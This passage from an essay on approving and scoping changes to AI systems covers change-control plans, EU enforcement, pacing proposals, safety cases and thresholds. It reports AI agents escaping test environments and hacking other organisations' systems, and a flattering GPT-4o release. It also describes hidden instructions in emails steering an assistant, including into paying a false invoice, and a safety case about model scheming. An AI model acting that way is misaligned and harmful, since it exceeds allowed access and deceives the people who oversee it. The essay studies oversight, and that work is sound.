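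- **An impact assessment.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

If a retrained version passes, the company documents the result and releases it without a new submission. If a version finds only 90% of strokes, the company can't release it under the plan. Using the software to look for tumours would need a new submission, however good the results, because changes under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use.

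The law also deals with small changes that add up. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. That comparison must use the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under a plan.

Outsiders often can't tell how good the plans are. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency and omitted technical details that a reader would need to judge a model's reliability and how it may change. The FDA may know more than the public, but a hospital could learn that its stroke software is allowed to change and still not know what test each new version must pass.

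### A plan for giving an agent email access

A provider could write a similar plan for a personal assistant that so far can only read a calendar and public web pages. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Change | The assistant may read new email and write drafts, and later send messages to people the user has written to before. The model and the other tools stay the same. |
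| Test | 3,000 emails containing hidden instructions, and 2,000 ordinary tasks that people check |
| Threshold | The assistant follows none of the hidden instructions and makes at most two serious mistakes in the ordinary tasks |
| Release | 1% of users get drafts for two weeks, then sending for two weeks, before everyone gets both |
| Trigger for rollback | One confirmed leak of private data, or more than one complaint per 10,000 messages sent |
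| Rollback | Within an hour, the provider cancels every email key, deletes the notes the assistant took from emails, and starts contacting affected users |

The provider could release email access as soon as the assistant passed, without having to argue about whether it is a "material" change. But the plan has several weak points.

Rollback is much less complete here than for the stroke software, where the company can reinstall the old version. Cancelling a key prevents further emails but doesn't retrieve those already sent. The provider could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, which would help if someone checked the outbox during that time.

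Passing the test with 3,000 emails suggests a failure rate below one in 1,000, but only for attacks like those tested. An attacker who finds one message that works can also send it to every user at once.

The trigger depends on complaints. If users report only a tenth of the serious mistakes, one complaint per 10,000 messages means one serious mistake per 1,000, the most the test allowed. A data leak might produce no complaints, since the victim may never find out.

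Two plans can also interact. Suppose the provider has another plan, to add a payment card, and tests the card on an assistant without email. The assistant passes both sets of tests and gets both tools. A hostile email then causes it to pay a false invoice. Each plan therefore has to list every tool the assistant will have, and the provider has to repeat the tests if that list or the model changes.

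A deeper difference from the FDA's scheme is that an assistant's intended use may be too broad to limit what it can do. Requiring stroke-detection software to stay within its intended use rules out a lot, but "help with everyday tasks" covers access to email, a bank account and the front-door lock. For an assistant with such a broad use, the list of permitted changes has to set the limit instead.

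### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that doesn't cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

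Unlike a carmaker, which needs California's permission before it adds a driving area, a model provider can add a tool without the Commission's prior permission. The Commission generally acts afterwards. Its powers apply to the model's provider, so they would be an indirect way to make an insurer restore an approval step.

The first test concerns incidents from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three other organisations' systems. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was questioning both companies. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic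 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents broke into other systems during tests, so the companies can argue that the exemption covers them. Without the exemption, researchers might need a compliance department before trying out an idea, which is a good reason to have it.

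The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape, even one that involved a real company like Hugging Face. The Act's rules for the most capable models give the Commission a stronger argument, because they require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission also treats later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, which would make it harder for a company to claim the exemption for a new version of a model it already sells.

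The exemption argument is strongest for an entirely new model that only employees use, which is a worrying place for a gap.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models this covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, with the government still making the final decision.

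### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US law to impose gates before a model is even finished. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training.
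- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- Models above certain capability thresholds could go ahead only with matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it substantially longer. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds a better one without people understanding or controlling the process. The rule would temporarily exclude one intended use from a model's operating scope, namely research that makes future models more capable. The exclusion would end after a period of time rather than on a test result, although evaluators could use that time for tests.

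The start and end dates would be easy to check, but the use could be hard to separate from other uses. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which its employees may still use the new model for safety and security work. A tool that a safety team builds with the model could easily help the people training the next model.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that 14 days is much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic past the point of no return, six such waits would add only 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happens during them.

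During the waiting period, researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model made their work 20% faster, they would need about 11.7 days with it to do what takes 14 days without it, so a 14-day wait would delay them by about 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15. Even if the new model doubled their speed, the 14-day wait would delay them by only a week. The waiting period therefore slows development only a little. Its main benefit is that people can examine a model before researchers use it to develop the next one.

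David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that they can afford and start-ups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that these would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. The arithmetic supports him, since a $5 million assessment is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and all of it for one that takes in $5 million.

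According to Parekh, however, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a firm that fine-tunes a small model to read invoices would be exempt. Sacks's objection is more convincing for a company catching up with the leaders, since it would have to take on all these duties, while the leaders already have the staff for them. Amodei also argues that obeying the new law shouldn't protect companies from being sued and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

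Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay let Anthropic move more people to security work, and the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

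New models seem to come out slowly enough for a proper evaluation. The EU's code suggests 20 business days, or four weeks, for most kinds of evaluation. Between June and November, Anthropic released a new version of Fable about every 11 weeks, so four weeks is over a third of the time between releases. But evaluators can run different tests at the same time and begin with unfinished versions, so the gate needn't delay each release by the full four weeks.

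If a company develops a new tool every week and tests each for four weeks, it always has four evaluations under way. By the time one ends, the company has released three other tools that the agent didn't have when the evaluation began, so the result applies to a configuration that no longer exists. The company could instead release tools in monthly batches and test each batch together, or use a change control plan with shorter tests for the less dangerous tools.

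A gate is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *V* × *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the new feature has a serious fault, *q* is the chance that the test finds it, *H* is the harm it would otherwise do, *V* is what the feature is worth per day, and *D* is the delay in days. Suppose email access is worth $100,000 a day. A delay of 28 days costs $2.8 million. If the chance of a serious fault is one in 20 and the test would find half of such faults, the gate pays for itself only if the harm would exceed $112 million. That is too much to expect from a calendar tool, but not from one that could expose a million people's mailboxes.

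The company making this calculation loses its own share of *V* immediately, while much of *H* would fall on other people. So it will tend to test less than society would want, unless law or the threat of lawsuits makes it pay for more of the harm.

Some companies hold products back anyway. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. Outsiders could check that condition only if Anthropic published how well the classifiers must perform.

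### Routine updates and changes left to users

If a new tool needs a four-week evaluation and a routine update doesn't, a product manager has a reason to call a new browser tool "an improvement to search". The manager may believe it, since users will mostly notice better answers.

The company can also avoid the evaluation by leaving the expansion to users. It can add a button that lets users connect any account, instead of giving the assistant email access itself. It can then say that each user chose the configuration, even though users can't test it and the company designed the button.

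A rule can deal with both tactics by ignoring the product's description. Before each release, software could compare the agent's keys, tools and token limits with those in the last assessed version, and hold the release if any had widened. A browser would show up as new network access, whatever the company called it. The rule could also treat offering a connection to users' accounts as an expansion by the provider, which would then have to test the agent with the accounts that users are likely to connect.

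Under a change control plan, a company that correctly labels a small expansion might wait a week instead of a month, so it would have less reason to mislabel it. The plan would also tempt companies to include larger changes, so somebody would have to check. If relabelling an expansion as a routine update saves a company $2.8 million, and auditors inspect one in ten routine updates and always recognise a false label, the fine would have to exceed $28 million to make relabelling unprofitable. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is easily enough for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, which could be fined $300 million. If auditors inspected only one update in 200, the fine would have to exceed $560 million, which is more than the maximum.

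## Should approval attach to the model, the system, the use or the company?

Audits and fines are worth their cost only if the scope they protect is useful. For a general-purpose model, there is a serious argument that it isn't:

1. Nobody can list the model's uses in advance.
2. Users and other companies make many of the expansions, so the company that got the approval often isn't the one that leaves the scope.
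3. A limit that nobody can hold is worse than no limit, because people rely on it.

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, and laws that try can reach absurdly far. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses a Texas bill that would have required an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect opportunities such as access to a job. The bill counted the small decisions that lead up to a larger one, so an employer who drafted a job description with a chatbot might have needed an assessment.

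A scope can limit a system's tools or access instead of listing its uses. For example, capping a payment card at $50 a day limits what an assistant can buy without anyone having to predict the purchases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) similarly allows an approval to cover a public release in which people use the system however they like, provided the developer specifies who can access it and how. This approach works for harm done through tools, but much less well for bad advice.

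The objection that other people can expand a model's use is decisive only for open weights, because nobody can refuse anything once the weights are public. Most expansions of a hosted model need something that a company can refuse, such as a key, a higher token limit or a connection to a mailbox. OpenAI can't see the insurer drop its approval step, but the insurer can, so it could hold a scope of its own. A scope can also be useful when people go beyond it, just as drug labels are still useful to doctors who often prescribe off-label.

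An unreliable limit can be worse than none if it leads people to check less. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 100 dangerous answers a year and staff check half of all its answers, so 50 dangerous ones get through. A certificate then restricts the assistant to approved documents, which halves the dangerous answers, but staff feel safer and check only a fifth. Now 40 dangerous answers a year get through while the limit holds, and 80 a year when it fails. The certificate therefore helps only if the limit holds more than three-quarters of the time. An assessor should certify only limits that somebody enforces.

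### What drug approval needs, and what AI lacks

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, wants an FDA-style approval system for it, according to *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). The US government doesn't want one, and in July 2026 the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there would be no formal licensing, according to *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026).

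An informal gate exists anyway. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a model that went through this process met a sensible standard. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes one planned exception.

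*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the formal version could work. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than they are, and a firm with more products on the way has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

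The system rests on conditions that took most of a century to develop:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A molecule | Other companies can fine-tune a model or build a scaffold around it, so it's unclear what counts as new |
| Known firms | A sponsor files the application | The main developers are known, but many deployers aren't |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, with statistics on their frequency | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
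| Visible testing | Firms register their trials, and the regulator sees the results | Developers document and share their tests inconsistently |
| Visible development | Insurers and police make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Large training runs use conspicuous amounts of computing power, but small modifications don't |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, liability law and a manageable number of firms | Professions and liability rules are at an early stage |

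Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing strict testing and release limits and, perhaps most important, the lack of well-defined risks that a regulator can measure in large samples. Some of their other points are out of date. For instance, outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so testing there is more visible than it was in 2024.

They don't conclude that approval is impossible. US drug approval developed in stages. The 1906 law only let the government inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. Even the mature system has gaps. Firms committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

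Approval requires a clearly defined product, which is one condition AI models don't yet meet and a written scope could supply. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Reports about an AI model are much harder to combine if one comes from a chatbot and the next from an agent with a payment card. If an approval covers a stated set of configurations, a regulator at least knows which reports to group together.

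### Approving the model's capabilities

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these:

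- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach this level. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 with stronger protections against hacking.

Thresholds suit an open-ended product because the model has the same abilities whatever the customer bought it for. OpenAI can test Astra's hacking ability once and apply the protections to both tutoring and tax software, without having to predict the next product.

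However, a threshold ignores most of the context. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that such thresholds determine what developers must do as capability rises, but do little to determine who may obtain the capability. They also don't prompt a new review when a product expands but the underlying model stays the same. OpenAI describes its always-on Dots agents as "built on existing model and agent capabilities", so their launch didn't move Astra across any new threshold, even though users could now connect their own accounts to it. OpenAI added an appendix on Dots to Astra's system card.

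The test also assumes a configuration. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". The evaluator has to choose the tools, the scaffold and the number of tokens, and the same model could fall below the threshold in one setup and cross it in another. So with a threshold, the scope question is about the evaluator's test setup instead of the customer's product, which makes it easier to answer but no less important.

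*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should bring more scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if legal duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This is a drawback of measuring dangerous abilities directly, which otherwise seems better than counting training compute.

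### Approving a written argument

According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case has four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and a scope within which the argument holds.

Suppose the insurer writes a short safety case for its original claims assistant. The objective is for staff to wrongly refuse at most one claim in 10,000 because of bad summaries.

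| Step in the argument | Evidence | Where the scope enters |
|---|---|---|
| A summary omits a decisive fact in at most one claim in 500 | No such omission in 1,500 test claims | The model version, the scaffold and the kinds of claim tested |
| Staff catch at least 95% of omissions before refusing a claim | Staff caught all 60 omissions that testers had planted | Only trained staff use it, and they read the whole file |
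| The assistant can't refuse a claim itself | It has no tools | Tools and autonomy |

Each of the two percentages holds with 95% confidence. Multiplying them gives a bound of 1 in 500 × 5%, or 1 in 10,000. If staff stop reading the files, nobody catches the omissions and the bound rises to 1 in 500, 20 times the objective. The safety case shows why leaving the scope matters and by how much, whereas a bare list of limits would show only that the insurer had left it.

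A case for a general-purpose model works the same way, but with broader assumptions. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The argument allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolds and prompts, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer must prepare a new case, much as the EU's code requires an update when a stated condition occurs.

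Developers may not define the scope clearly. In one published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). They praised its clear structure, but they couldn't tell whether "the model" included a scaffold, long-term memory, tools or guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case for a real decision or only as research.

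These omissions affect the argument. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need stealth as good as a top human's to cause severe harm. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The failure required no stealth, only access to a channel through which a mistake could reach millions of machines. Whether a model could do something similar depends heavily on whether anyone has connected it to such a channel.

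A safety case can also become a document that merely confirms a decision, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call "paper safety" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that developers make a safety case for a model's release before they start developing it. That might help, although such an early case would have to rely on guesses about what the model will be able to do.

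Listing assumptions is also harder than promising to list them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company acknowledged in its framework that its safety cases would need many assumptions, but didn't spell them out. An assumption can trigger a review only if it is written down and someone or something checks it. For vehicles and drones, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each component have explicit assumptions, such as a minimum sensor quality, and report a degraded status when one fails. The insurer's software could similarly report that a new tool had been added, but not that an employee had stopped reading.

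### Approving the worst configuration

An assessor could instead assume that somebody will eventually grant the model every permission, and approve it only if it would still be safe. Nobody would then need to detect an expansion, because the approval would already cover it. Something like this is the only realistic test for open-weight models, which is why OpenAI deliberately trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss before releasing it.

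For other models, worst-case approval could rule out a great many acceptable uses. If wider settings are never safer, a model that passes at level 3 throughout the earlier table but fails at the widest setting could have a written scope of 243 configurations. Worst-case approval would allow none of them. A clinic couldn't use the model to write referral letters, because someone else with different permissions could use it to attack a power grid.

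Carpenter and Ezell warn against this kind of rule. In their view, a horrific result imagined in an exercise doesn't justify the most restrictive response, and a regulator should also consider how people would defend themselves. The exercise may also miss the real worst case. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A more reasonable version would assume only the permissions that the provider can't withhold. If OpenAI hosts a model and offers no fine-tuning, the assessor could leave out altered weights, but would have to include a careless user who gives the model access to their whole mailbox. This version would block far fewer products, but the assessor would need a list of what the provider can reliably prevent, which is itself an operating scope.

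### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would regulate the developer as a whole. A law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for frontier AI. Companies' duties could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear plants do.

The safety of a hosted AI model depends on monitoring, security and updates that the company carries out every day. This makes the model more like a banking product than a drug. A safe banking product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, whereas a drug manufacturer can't normally do anything that suddenly makes a drug riskier after it has shipped.

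A company-level rule also still works when the technology changes. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under the main California bill of that year, but a rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered it. A company-level rule can also cover failures that no test of a model would find, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

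But a company's good conduct doesn't prove that a particular product is safe. OpenAI had a release process when it shipped the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that testing a product isn't enough either, without checking the organisation behind it. Aviation and nuclear regulators check both the product and the organisation.

A more serious weakness is that some developers may escape coverage. A developer might try to split $9 billion of spending among ten subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. But they admit that they don't have "any very good answer" for how to regulate these systems if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers.

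Under their proposal, regulators wouldn't need to define a "new model". The company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it called the change a new model, a new system or an update. A product manager couldn't avoid disclosure just by calling a browser "an improvement to search". But the company would still have to judge whether adding the browser is a major decision, which requires a comparison with what the model could reach before. It would have to make the same judgement under the EU's "material change", and would have the same reason to decide that a change is minor.

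### The insurer's three changes

The insurer first opened its assistant to policyholders, then let it pay claims, and then stopped approving small payments. The approaches would respond very differently:

| What the approval covers | Response to the three changes |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | None, because the model is the same |
| A safety case for the assistant | A review each time, because each change breaks a stated assumption |
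| The worst configuration | None, because the assessor allowed for such changes from the start |
| The developer's conduct | None, because the insurer doesn't develop frontier models |
| A written scope | A new assessment each time |

The safety case and the written scope respond to the same events because they contain the same limits. Capability thresholds and company-level rules miss all three changes, but they would catch things the insurer's scope could not, such as a new model that can break into well-protected networks or a developer that lets someone steal a model.

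A regulator can attach approval to more than one of these. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out that many fields already regulate several stages of a product's life. The important thing is who is responsible for what. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* argues that the exact boundary between a model and a system matters only for ensuring that no duty is left unassigned between two parties. Here, OpenAI could be responsible for the model's hacking ability, its weights and its filters, and the insurer for its users, the payment tool and the approval step.

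The insurer can't do its part alone, because it knows little about how OpenAI tested the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered a similar problem for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that customers would benefit from a "component" safety case, which is a developer's argument about the model alone that a customer can build into an argument about the whole product. Frontier developers don't currently provide these, so the insurer could test its own assistant on 1,500 claims but would have to take the developer's word for much of the rest.
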